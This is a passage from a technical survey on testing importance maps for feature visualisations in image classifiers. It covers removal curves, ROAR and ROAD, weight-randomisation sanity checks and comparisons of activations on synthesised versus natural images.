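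The two curves also favour different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that deletion scores improve as maps become sharper, while insertion scores improve as maps become more spread out, because a spread-out map adds more secondary evidence early on. The paper prefers deletion because its early steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts far from it. The early steps largely determine either score, so some studies stop before all the pixels are gone. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions cut-offs of 3.6, 30 and 50 per cent of the image.

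All these scores were designed for natural images, and the class probability is a poor measure for synthesised ones. Suppose an optimised image has a target logit of 30, the strongest rival has 15, and the other classes are negligible. Removing a region that lowers the target logit to 20 takes away a third of it, but the probability only falls from almost 1 to 0.993, so the deletion curve stays almost flat and the region looks unimportant. Plotting the quantity the optimiser maximised is better. To compare curves from different units, one can divide this quantity by its value for the intact image. For logits, one first subtracts the value for the fill alone from both.

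### Does the region separate the target from its rivals?

A region that passes every test so far may support other classes as much as it supports the target, so a test of discrimination has to use the margin between the target and a rival class. In this invented example, the target is "hartebeest", the rival is "impala", and a researcher removes two regions of equal area, one at a time.

| Image | Target logit | Rival logit | Margin |
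|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Region A (the flank) removed | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Region B (the horns) removed | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Region A has twice the effect of region B on the target (6 against 3), so an ordinary removal test would rank it first. But region A supports the impala nearly as much, so removing it only shrinks the target's margin over the impala from 3 to 2. Removing region B reduces the margin to zero.

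Under softmax, the ratio of two class probabilities is e raised to the power of the margin between their logits. For the intact image, "hartebeest" is about 20 times as likely as "impala". It is about 7 times as likely without the flank, and equally likely without the horns.

The margin needs random controls too. If random regions of the same area and shape shrink it by 1 on average, region A has no more effect than a random region, and region B shrinks the margin by 2 more than a random region does. The researcher also has to choose the rival class before looking at the results. In a network with 1,000 classes, almost any region will greatly reduce the margin over some class, so choosing the rival afterwards makes almost any region look discriminative.

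For a channel or neuron, the rivals are other units in the same layer, whose raw activations may have very different scales. A fall of 5 could be large for one channel and small for another. Dividing each unit's activation by its standard deviation over a set of photographs makes the values comparable before the subtraction.

*GANMEX* (2020) applied a related test to images from existing datasets. Its maps mark what separates an image's class from one other chosen class. For each pair of classes, the researchers removed the marked pixels from the images of both and trained a new classifier to tell the damaged images apart. Better maps should make this classifier less accurate. Maps made with reference images chosen to represent the other class did better than maps made with blank ones. However, the test shows which pixels separate two classes in the data, and a given network may rely on different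 pixels.

### Does the fill itself lower the response?

Covering part of a photograph with grey makes it unlike anything in the training data, so the response may fall for that reason and not because important content is missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs classified only 0.5 per cent of the damaged ones correctly, compared with 76.68 per cent of the intact ones. When they trained new networks on the damaged photographs, accuracy reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the useful information was still in the pictures, and the original network had failed mainly because it had never seen any like them.

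Hooker and colleagues' remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, then trains a new network from scratch, so that it is trained on the same kind of damage it is tested on. The more accuracy drops, the better the map. They first tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 input features, only four of which carried information. They used the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking appear to work, but with retraining it did not fall until the 12 useless features were gone.

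On photographs, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one) all seemed to work without retraining, but they did worse than a random ranking under ROAR. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from several noisy copies of the image, did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the top-ranked pixels and retraining, but all the methods scored similarly. Finding pixels that are enough for a retrained network is apparently easy, which is one reason not to rely on a keep-only test alone.

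#### Problems with retraining

ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, but the maps explain the original one. If accuracy stays high after the highlighted pixels are removed, the retrained network may have learned to use pixels that the original ignored.

Retraining also lets the network use the positions of the missing pixels as an extra clue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of classifying images by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the left for one class and on the right for the other. The retrained network can tell the class from the hole's position, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the good map a bad score.

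Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD (remove and debias), which fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so that the removed region is hard to detect. With this fill, skipping the retraining did not significantly change their results and reduced computation by up to 99 per cent.

A map's smoothness can also distort its score. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, and found that Grad-CAM and the fixed-area masks of Fong and colleagues slightly outperformed the paper's own maps. After smoothing, the paper's maps did about as well as the other two methods.

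In 2026, Song and colleagues presented a systematic test of this. They blurred importance maps before using them. Blurring ignores the network, so it cannot add information about it, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD result in 78 of 81. They also constructed a case in which a map that contains no information about the network scores better than an accurate one. The images have two pixels, and the label depends only on pixel 1. An accurate map ranks pixel 1 first for some networks and pixel 2 first for others, depending on which pixel each network is supposed to rely on. A map that always ranks pixel 1 first gets a better score, because removing that pixel always destroys the information about the label.

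The shape of the highlighted regions can bias comparisons between maps of feature visualisations, because activation overlays are smooth by construction and gradient masks tend to be grainy. The direction of the bias depends on the procedure, since scattered damage did little harm to the retrained networks but ruined the original one. Comparing each map with random regions of matching shape deals with both cases.

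#### What this means for a synthesised image

Retraining cannot be used to test an existing feature visualisation, because the image was made for one unit of one network, and a newly trained network has different units. The intact image is also already unlike the training photographs, so a comparison between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is impossible.

Matched random regions are the practical answer, since they receive the same fill and make the image strange in much the same way. They do not remove the problem completely, because a grey patch creates harder edges in a vivid pattern than in a faint background, and the marked region is usually the vivid one. Soft edges and a fill like ROAD's reduce this difference. People who train their own network can also cover random patches of the training photographs with the fill, so that the network has already been trained on images that contain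 it.

### Parts that can replace one another

A removal test can miss an important region if another part of the image keeps the response high without it. In the earlier example of a synthesised dog's head, removing either eye alone lowers the response by only 1, but removing both lowers it by 9. A map that marks a single eye would therefore fail the test, even though the unit responds to eyes.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in ROAR, where accuracy may not fall until every one of several redundant features is removed. They recommend testing many removal levels and looking for a sudden drop. A deletion curve shows this drop early if the map ranks both eyes highly. If the map ranks one eye last, the drop comes late and the map scores poorly, which is fair if the map is meant to rank everything that matters. A keep-only test can show that one eye is enough to produce the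 response. Another option is to remove candidate regions in pairs and compare the joint fall with the sum of the separate falls. Here the joint fall is 9 and the separate falls add up to 2, because each eye can substitute for the other.

Images made with the channel objective are an extreme case. Suppose a picture contains 20 equal copies of the pattern, and the response is the sum of their contributions. Removing any four copies lowers the response by 20 per cent, whether or not they are in the marked fifth, so the extra fall from removing the marked fifth is zero. That result is correct, since no part of the picture matters more than the rest. Testing which part of the pattern itself matters requires an image synthesised for a single neuron.

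### Masks optimised on the test itself

Some masks are bound to do well because a program built them by maximising the very quantity that the test measures. The fixed-area masks of Fong and colleagues normally maximise the response to the visible part. They also describe a version that minimises the response to what remains after the part is removed, and a hybrid that does both:

m* = argmax L(m ⊗ x) − L((1 − m) ⊗ x)

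The hybrid maximises the difference between the results of a keep-only test and a removal test, so a high score on those tests shows little more than that the optimiser worked.

Their photograph of a porcupine is an extreme example. The logit was higher with about 15 per cent of the picture visible and the rest blurred than with the whole photograph visible. Blurring only a marked 20 per cent lowered the logit about as much as blurring everything. If the masks came from their usual objective, which considers only the visible part, the second result is more informative because that objective does not directly optimise for it. However, both tests used the same blur.

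RISE has a milder form of the problem. It finds a pixel's importance by darkening random combinations of pixels and averaging the class probability over the combinations that leave that pixel visible. The deletion test also darkens pixels and records the class probability, which gives RISE an advantage over Grad-CAM. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* trains the network itself to achieve good insertion and deletion scores.

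The remedy is to test the mask under conditions that were not used in the optimisation. For a mask fitted with blur, one can fill the hidden area with noise, a plain colour or pieces of photographs. One can also crop, shift and rescale the image and its mask together before passing them to the network. If the visible part gives a response of 9 with the original blur but only 3 with noise, and random regions give 2 with noise, then most of the apparent success depended on the blur. The alpha channel of Mordvintsev and colleagues needs the same kind of test. It was optimised with smooth noise behind the transparent areas, so we would learn little from a keep-only test on smooth noise, and photographs would make a better background.

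### A test of synthesised images on real neurons

A stricter check is to optimise images on one system and measure the response in another. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, did this with mice. They recorded how neurons in the visual cortex responded to 5,100 photographs and trained convolutional networks to predict those responses. They used the networks to synthesise images overnight, and the next day they showed the images to the mice while recording from the same neurons.

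For each neuron, the researchers first made the image with the strongest predicted response. They then made 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping at least 85 per cent of that predicted response. In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75 per cent of the response to the first image, so the network's predictions largely held in real neurons.

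Comparing a neuron's images shows which regions can change without weakening its response much. Many neurons had a receptive field with two separate parts, one where different crops of the same texture all kept the response strong and one that required a particular pattern. As a control, Ding and colleagues used random alterations of the strongest image and patches of natural images, chosen to differ from it in total pixel values by as much as the neuron's other images did. Both kinds produced much weaker responses, so the neurons tolerated specific changes rather than any change of that size.

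The study suggests that a removal test on a classifier could fill the marked region with another crop of the region's own texture. However, it did not test importance maps, and its networks imitate neurons instead of classifying photographs. Suppose the response is 10 for the intact image, 9 with the other crop and 3 with grey. The response then depends on the texture in that region but not on its exact arrangement. If the other crop also lowers the response to 3, the arrangement matters. An importance map would highlight the region equally in both cases.

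## Does the map depend on the model, or would any network give it?

A map can do well in a removal test even if it contains no information about the network. In an image synthesised for a neuron, the most vivid pattern usually lies where the neuron is most sensitive, so a program that only marks sharp edges might pick out the right area. One can rule this out by changing the network or the unit and checking whether the map changes too.

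### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two checks of this kind for existing images. One replaces the network's learned weights with random ones. The other trains a second network of the same design on the same pictures with shuffled labels. Both checks compare the maps that a method produces for the same image on the original and altered networks. If the maps are much the same, the method is insensitive to what the network has learned.

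Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. In the cascading version, they randomised the last layer first and worked back towards the input until no learned weights remained, which took 17 stages for Inception v3. In the independent version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in all the others.

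They compared the maps with four measures:

- Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels
- the same correlation for absolute values, which ignores whether a pixel counts for or against the class
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the averages and variation of small patches
- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges

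As a calibration, they compared maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, and all four measures came out within 0.005 of zero.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed at any stage. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, also failed. For one network that estimated children's ages from X-rays, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps with trained and random weights. But the result depends partly on how similarity is measured. On SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps changed about as little as those of the two methods that failed.

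Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The rank correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the correlation between their absolute values stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the image shows through even when the gradients are random.

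For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they reproduced those labels for more than 95 per cent of the training pictures. The networks could only memorise the labels, and their accuracy on new pictures was no better than guessing. Gradient maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps also changed, but they still marked most of each digit, which a viewer could easily accept as a sensible explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists a variant that shuffles only some of the labels.

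A very small network shows how random weights can produce a plausible map. Suppose it slides one 3 × 3 filter w over a grey image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Away from the borders, the gradient of this sum l for one pixel is

∂l/∂x(i, j) = Σₖ Σₘ a(i + k, j + m) · w(k, m)

where k and m run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area, all the values of a are the same, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, some of them switch and the gradient changes. The map therefore shows edges even though the network has learned nothing.

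### What do the checks measure?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail a model-randomisation test because of the images used. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a map should mark it whether the network is trained or not. ImageNet photographs have a milder form of the problem, since most show one object near the centre.

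They therefore made images in which only one part determines the label. Each image contained two small photographs, one from each of two groups of five classes, and the label depended only on the photograph from the first group. If that photograph shows an espresso and the other shows a baboon, a correct map marks only the espresso. They trained a ResNet-18 to about 77 per cent accuracy on this task. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both marked only the espresso in the trained network but marked both photographs in a random one, so guided backpropagation now passed the test. The evidence consists of example maps rather than average scores, but it shows that guided backpropagation does not always fail.

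Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further objections. First, the tests favour noisy maps. Two unrelated noise maps are barely similar, so a method that ignores the network and outputs fresh noise each time gets an excellent score. Plain gradients are noisy, which partly explains their good results.

Second, randomising from the output end preserves much of the network's behaviour. Suppose one group of activations is at least five times as strong as another of the same size. By a theorem in the paper, random weights in the next layer have at most about a 6 per cent chance of giving the weaker group the larger positive contribution. Strongly active areas therefore tend to remain important. In networks like ResNet-34, skip connections also carry activations past the randomised layer. Binder and colleagues randomised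 one such layer and found that the new logits were still clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should not have changed much.

They also compared the randomisation ranking with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which replaced the regions each map ranked highest with blurred patches. Guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly outperformed plain gradients and integrated gradients, whereas the randomisation test had ranked them the other way round. Occlusion has its own faults, but the contradiction supports their recommendation to use randomisation as a yes-or-no test and not to rank the methods that pass.

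### Revised versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two revisions of the randomisation test. One of them, the smooth version, randomises the network starting from the input end and averages the maps from 50 noisy copies of an image before making the comparison. Averaging made gradient methods look worse, and the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18.

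The efficient version doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's values into B bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram:

ξ = −Σ_b p_b · log p_b

where p_b is the share of pixels in bin b. The score is the relative rise in entropy when all the weights become random. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. This avoids the bias towards noise, but a histogram ignores where the values are, so moving the highlighted patch to another corner would not change the score.

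The efficient version ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient methods. The maps from all ten methods changed to some degree, so all passed the yes-or-no test. A purely random map usually ranked low but not always last. Hedström and colleagues also rated how reliably each test responded to minor and severe disturbances. The revised versions generally did better than the original, but none scored above 0.74 out of 1.

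Recent papers still use different procedures. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised only the last three layers of VGG-16 and found that maps from SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, barely changed, with a HOG similarity of about 0.99 and a rank correlation of about 1.00. Some similarity was expected because the lower layers were intact, so full randomisation would be a clearer test. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomised every layer, using 565 ImageNet photographs. Some methods then produced completely flat maps, for which correlation is undefined, and the paper counted their similarity as zero. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomised ten layers chosen at random and added a check that shuffles the image's pixels.

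*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the random network as a null hypothesis, like a placebo group in a medical trial. Its title refers to a study that scanned a dead salmon's brain and, using the standard analysis of the time, found apparent responses to photographs of people. The paper also suggests comparing against a network with a single random block or one saved partway through training, and calls beating a random network a low bar. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise considers such checks necessary but not sufficient.

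### Three designs for synthesised images

All these experiments used existing images, where only the map can change. With a feature visualisation, a new network or a new random start can also change the image. Three designs separate changes in the map from changes in the image, but using them to test maps on synthesised images is only a proposal.

| What stays the same | What changes | Closest published results |
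|---|---|---|
| The image | The network's weights | Many tests on natural images |
| The image and the network | The unit the map is for | Tests on natural images that compare classes |
| The network and the unit | The random start, and with it the image and the map | Comparisons of synthesised images without maps |

#### Keep the image and randomise the network

One synthesises the image on the trained network, computes its map, then randomises all the weights and computes the map again for the same image. A stable average requires several random networks. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains forecasts by graph-based models of weather and climate, makes three useful comparisons: the trained model's map with a random model's map, the maps of different random models with one another, and both kinds of map with the input. In a hurricane example, maps from random models resembled one another more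 than they resembled the trained model's map, so the random models had something in common that did not come from training.

Maps from trained and random networks may differ only because the method is noisy. To check for this, one adds a little noise to the synthesised image, recomputes the map on the trained network and correlates it with the original map. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these repeats correlate with the original at 0.95. If the maps from random networks correlate with it at 0.9, that counts against the method, because the weights hardly affect the map. A correlation of 0.3 would be a pass. But if the repeats correlate at only 0.35, a correlation of 0.3 for the random networks shows little except that the method is noisy.

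The procedure has to suit the type of map:

- An activation overlay for a channel in layer 10 depends only on layers 1 to 10. Randomising the layers above leaves it exactly the same, which is correct and not a failure. The test must randomise the layers below.
- MACO's mask adds up gradients from every step of the synthesis. One can save the image from each step, pass these images through the random network and add up the new gradients.
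- A fixed-area mask needs a new optimisation on the random network.
- An alpha channel has no equivalent test, because the optimiser chooses the opacity and the colours together.

Yona and Greenfeld's objection applies here too. An image for a single neuron often has one vivid pattern on a faint background, so even a random network may respond most strongly to that pattern. For channels and logits, one can place the image beside another synthesised for a different unit and compute the map for the combined picture. The trained network's map should be stronger on the half synthesised for the target unit, while maps from random networks should not be consistently stronger on either half.

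One can also synthesise a new image on the random network, although this changes both the image and the map. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) used an untrained VGG network to generate textures that matched those of existing pictures. It points out that if an untrained network gives similar visualisations, they reflect the network's architecture and not its training. For masks, the most useful comparison is an average over many runs. If the average mask from random networks is bright in the middle, the synthesis procedure or the architecture probably causes that brightness.

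#### Keep the image and the network, change the unit

This test takes the image synthesised for the target unit and computes the map for a different unit. If maps for unrelated units are nearly identical to the target unit's map, that counts against the method, because the map shows what stands out in the image rather than what matters for the unit's activation.

The Random Logit test is the published version for natural images. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies it to remote-sensing images, using SSIM to compare the map for the correct class with the map for another class. Lower similarity is better, so noise again scores well unless the test includes repeats for the same unit.

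On an image of a hartebeest, maps for the "hartebeest" and "impala" units may rightly overlap, so the "lorry" unit is a better first comparison. But an unrelated unit may hardly respond to the image at all, and normalisation would exaggerate its tiny values, so one should report the raw responses too. The combined picture from the previous design also helps because it contains something for both units, and the highlighted area should move from one half to the other when the unit changes.

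#### Keep the unit and synthesise again

A method should pick out similar content in different images for the same unit. However, *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* notes that every run of the same objective produces a different layout, with landmarks such as eyes in different places. This makes a comparison by pixel misleading. If two masks each cover a share p of the image and do not overlap, their correlation is

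r = −p / (1 − p)

For masks that cover a fifth of the image, this is −0.25, so two masks that correctly mark an eye on the left of one image and on the right of the other would score worse than random masks, which average about zero. Masks that always mark the centre would score 1, the maximum.

It is better to compare what the regions contain. This can be done by cutting out the marked region of each image, centring it on a plain background and passing it through a second trained network. Averaging one layer's activations over all positions gives a list of numbers that depends little on the original layout. The similarity of these lists can then be measured between different runs of the same unit, and between runs of different units. Using a second network avoids a circular result, because every image for a unit was made to excite that unit in the first network.

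Marked regions should also be more alike than randomly placed regions of the same shape, which will be somewhat alike because images for one unit share much of their content. Suppose the marked regions have an average similarity of 0.8 between runs. If random regions reach 0.5 and marked regions for different units reach 0.3, the map consistently finds something specific to the unit. If random regions also reach 0.8, the map does no better than random placement, which counts against the method.

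Maps can differ between runs even when the method works. A unit that responds to both eyes and fur may produce eyes in one run and fur in another, and a good map would mark whichever appears. With ten or more runs, one can check whether the marked regions fall into a few recurring groups. The map's entropy, the size of the marked region and the extra fall in response when that region is removed also need no alignment, but they do not show whether the runs produced the same content.

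Alternatively, one can make the layouts match. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* builds each image from a part shared by all the images and a part of its own, which encourages landmarks to appear in the same places. This makes pixels easier to compare, but the runs are no longer independent, so some of the agreement comes from the shared part.

### Edges and the centre

Two controls take almost no computation and do not use the network. An edge detector measures how sharply the brightness x changes around each pixel:

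E(i, j) = √((x(i + 1, j) − x(i − 1, j))² + (x(i, j + 1) − x(i, j − 1))²)

Blurring E until it is about as smooth as the map makes the comparison fairer. The other control is the central region from the removal test, drawn as a fixed disc. The disc needs a radius of about 57 pixels to cover a fifth of a 224 × 224-pixel image.

Adebayo and colleagues compared edge detection with importance maps for photographs and found that the maps most similar to the edges came from guided backpropagation and its variants, the methods least sensitive to randomisation. One proposal is to use both controls as comparisons in a removal test on synthesised images. Suppose a unit's response falls from 10 to 3 when the fifth of the image marked by the map is removed, to 3.5 when the fifth with the strongest edges is removed, to 6 for the disc and to 8 for random regions. Removing the marked fifth lowers the response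 by 5 more than removing random regions, but by only 0.5 more than removing the strongest edges, so an edge detector could have achieved most of the map's apparent success without using the network.

A tie between the mask and the disc is harder to interpret for single neurons, because the pattern usually does lie in the middle of the image. It helps to synthesise another image for a neuron a few columns away in the same channel. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the receptive field shifts by 16 pixels per column, so the pattern should shift too, and a useful mask should follow it while the disc stays where it is.

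## Does what is highlighted in a synthesised image also matter in natural images?

An importance map can be accurate for a synthesised image and still mislead people about photographs. Removal and randomisation tests measure how a network responds to the synthesised image or to altered copies of it, but people usually make a feature visualisation to learn how a unit responds to the images the network normally receives. Suppose a mask marks an ear in a synthesised image, and removing the ear halves the unit's response. Ears in photographs may still have little effect on the unit, because the optimiser can give an ear colours and textures that no real ear has, and the unit may be responding to those.

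To answer this question, researchers have mostly examined whether a network processes synthesised images in the same way as photographs. If it doesn't, even an accurate map of the important parts of a synthesised image may reveal little about photographs. Even if the processing is the same, one still has to test whether the highlighted part matters in photographs.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

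In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) first showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualisations mislead viewers. They then tested an unaltered network, Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet). Two photographs of cats both show paws and ears, so they should activate many of the same neurons on the way to the "cat" logit. A good visualisation of that logit should activate those neurons too.

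They chose class logits because, unlike most units inside a network, it is clear what each of them should respond to. For each layer, they recorded the activations that two images produced and computed Spearman's rank correlation between them. This gave three averages per layer: ρ_same for two photographs of the same class, ρ_diff for photographs of different classes, and ρ_vis for a photograph and a visualisation of the same class. They then rescaled the last of these:

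s = (ρ_vis − ρ_diff) / (ρ_same − ρ_diff)

A score of 1 means that the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and a score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of another class do. For example, if photographs of the class had a correlation of 0.50 with one another and 0.40 with photographs of another class, and the visualisation had a correlation of 0.42 with photographs of its class, the score would be (0.42 − 0.40) / (0.50 − 0.40) = 0.2.

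Comparing every pair of photographs in every layer would have taken about 1,800 years of computation. The researchers therefore picked ten classes at random, used Olah and colleagues' method to make ten visualisations for each class, and computed a sample of the comparisons. They left out photographs the network had misclassified.

The score was close to 0 throughout roughly the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that visualisations of a class were about as similar to photographs of that class as photographs of other classes were. The similarity rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

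Differences in the earliest layers are not a major concern, because a picture can have unusual colours and edges and still show the right object. But the low scores continued into layers that researchers associate with parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. They recommend using the visualisations to form hypotheses, but not to confirm them.

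That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. The correlation treats every position in an activation map as a separate value, and the largest layer has 802,816 of them. Photographs often have the object near the middle, while a class visualisation may have pieces of it scattered everywhere. The correlation could therefore be lower simply because the same channels are active in different places. Averaging each channel over its positions before comparing the images would show how much of the gap comes from layout. The experiment also covers only one network and one way of synthesising images. It scored whole images without masks, so it doesn't show whether the vivid parts are closer to natural images than their surroundings are.

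A high score would not be conclusive either, because two images can produce similar activations in a layer for different reasons. Geirhos and colleagues call their check necessary but not sufficient.

*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) used a different comparison. It optimised sparse changes to a white image until an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers, gave the result a high similarity to a chosen target. It then gradually blended this image x_s with a real picture of the target, x_n:

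x_α = (1 − α) · x_s + α · x_n

As α rose from 0 to 1, the similarity often dropped sharply and recovered only when the real picture dominated. This suggests that the encoder can produce the same output for two very different kinds of image. However, the evidence is limited to example paths, and the nearly blank images are unlike most feature visualisations. Blending also produces a double exposure, which could lower the similarity by itself. Blending two photographs of the same target would show how large that effect is.

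### What a visualisation cannot guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also ask what a viewer could conclude from perfect visualisations. They treat a unit as a function f that turns an image into an activation between 0 and 1. The viewer receives the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and both activations, and must predict f(x) for a new image x.

One rule always works to some extent. A viewer who guesses the midpoint between the two activations is never wrong by more than half the range:

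|f(x) − (f_max + f_min)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

Their main theorem shows that no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any unit, there is another unit with exactly the same visualisations for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

For example, suppose a picture has a single pixel, and two units both have an activation of 0 when it is black (0) and 1 when it is white (1). The first unit's activation stays at 0 until the pixel reaches 0.5, then rises steadily to 1. The second unit's activation rises steadily from the start, reaches 1 when the pixel reaches 0.5, then stays at 1. When the pixel is grey (0.5), the first unit's activation is 0 and the second's is 1, but the viewer has the same information about both units.

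Knowing that f is a neural network, even one trained to minimise its errors, does not help, and neither does knowing that f is monotonic (brighter pixels never lower the activation, or never raise it). A second theorem shows that the viewer cannot reliably do even the easier task of telling whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The viewer can always predict f(x) exactly only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with one input.

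A mask adds information about which changes to the synthesised image affect the unit, but this limit remains because two units could respond identically to all those changes and still respond differently to photographs.

The theorems describe the worst case and do not show how often trained networks contain units that mislead a viewer. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open, but note that their counterexamples are simple functions a network could easily learn. They also looked for evidence that simpler units are easier to understand. For 84 units in Inception-V1, they started from photographs and measured how much the gradient changed direction in the first steps of optimisation. People had understood the units with smaller changes somewhat better (rank correlation −0.36). This support is weak, because a second measure of simplicity showed no relation.

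### Keeping the activations natural

Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) of Leap Labs replied in *Prototype Generation* that a better synthesis method can pass the layer-by-layer check. Their prototypes are class visualisations whose activations should stay close to those of natural images.

Their method optimises pixels directly instead of Fourier coefficients. It first adjusts a random image until the network gives every class about the same score. It then raises the target logit while penalising large differences between neighbouring pixels. At each of the 512 steps, it randomly rotates, shifts and rescales the image by much larger amounts than Olah and colleagues used.

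They compared each prototype P with the average activations Ā of 100 photographs of its class, using Spearman's correlation and the L1 distance. The distance adds up the absolute differences over all layers l:

D_P = Σₗ |Āₗ − Aₗ(P)|

The correlation depends only on the order of the activations, while the distance also depends on their size. If one image produces activations of 1, 2 and 3 and another produces 10, 20 and 30, their correlation is 1, but the distance between them is 54.

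The experiment covered 11 random ImageNet classes. Prototypes were closer to the class average by L1 distance than individual photographs were in 55 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 and 150 of 223 layers of InceptionV1. The table gives the average correlations with the class average over all layers.

| Image compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype of the class | 0.54 | 0.56 |
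| Photograph of the class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photograph of another class | 0.41 | 0.40 |

For three example classes in ResNet-18, prototypes scored between 0.53 and 0.61, while images made with the older method scored between 0.22 and 0.33. The synthesis method therefore makes a large difference to the score.

But this comparison is easier to pass than the one made by Geirhos and colleagues, who compared visualisations with individual photographs. Suppose a channel has an activation of 0 in half the photographs of a class and 10 in the other half. The average is 5, so a prototype with an activation of 5 matches it perfectly, while every photograph is 5 away from it. A prototype can therefore be closer to the average than real photographs are without the network processing it as it processes any of them.

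Tagade and Rumbelow also chose their random transformations by trying 125 combinations and keeping the one with the highest correlation. Part of the good result may come from this tuning. But they tuned on goldfish in ResNet-18, and goldfish were not among the 11 test classes, so the settings carried over to other classes and to a second network.

They accept that they have no proof that prototypes will always be informative. They respond to the theorems by arguing that ordinary test sets have the same weakness, since two networks can perform identically on a test set and differ on some future picture. That is a good reason not to demand certainty, but we still need to measure how reliable any particular highlighted part is.

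### Matching reference images

VITAL goes further and makes natural activations the goal of the synthesis. For each channel in several layers, it compares how strong the activations are in the synthesised image and in a set of reference images, ignoring where they occur. Görgün and colleagues call the procedure sort-matching:

1. Sort the channel's activations for each reference image from lowest to highest.
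2. Average the references rank by rank.
3. Give the lowest activation in the synthesised image the lowest average as its target, the second lowest the second average, and so on.
4. Change the image to reduce the mean squared difference between the activations and their targets.

Suppose two references have sorted activations of 0, 1, 3, 7 and 0, 3, 5, 9. Their averages are 0, 2, 4 and 8. If the synthesised image has activations of 3, 0, 5 and 1 at four positions, their targets, matched by rank, are 4, 0, 8 and 2, and the mean squared difference is (1 + 0 + 9 + 1)/4 = 2.75. An image full of repeated eyes would have too many high activations in an eye-detecting channel, so the procedure discourages this repetition.

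The references for a class are 50 random training photographs, and those for a neuron inside the network are patches from different photographs that activate it strongly. The choice of references matters because the optimiser copies their statistics. Görgün and colleagues tested this by adding pictures from outside the class to the references for ResNet-50. They then classified the synthesised images with ResNet-50 itself and with CLIP, a separate network that matches pictures with text.

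| Pictures from outside the class | Correct according to ResNet-50 | Correct according to CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 56.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 47.3% |

With unsuitable references, CLIP recognised far fewer of the images, but ResNet-50 still classified almost all of them correctly. Some of what a viewer sees in a VITAL image therefore comes from the references and has little effect on the network's decision. VITAL's mask can also highlight this content.

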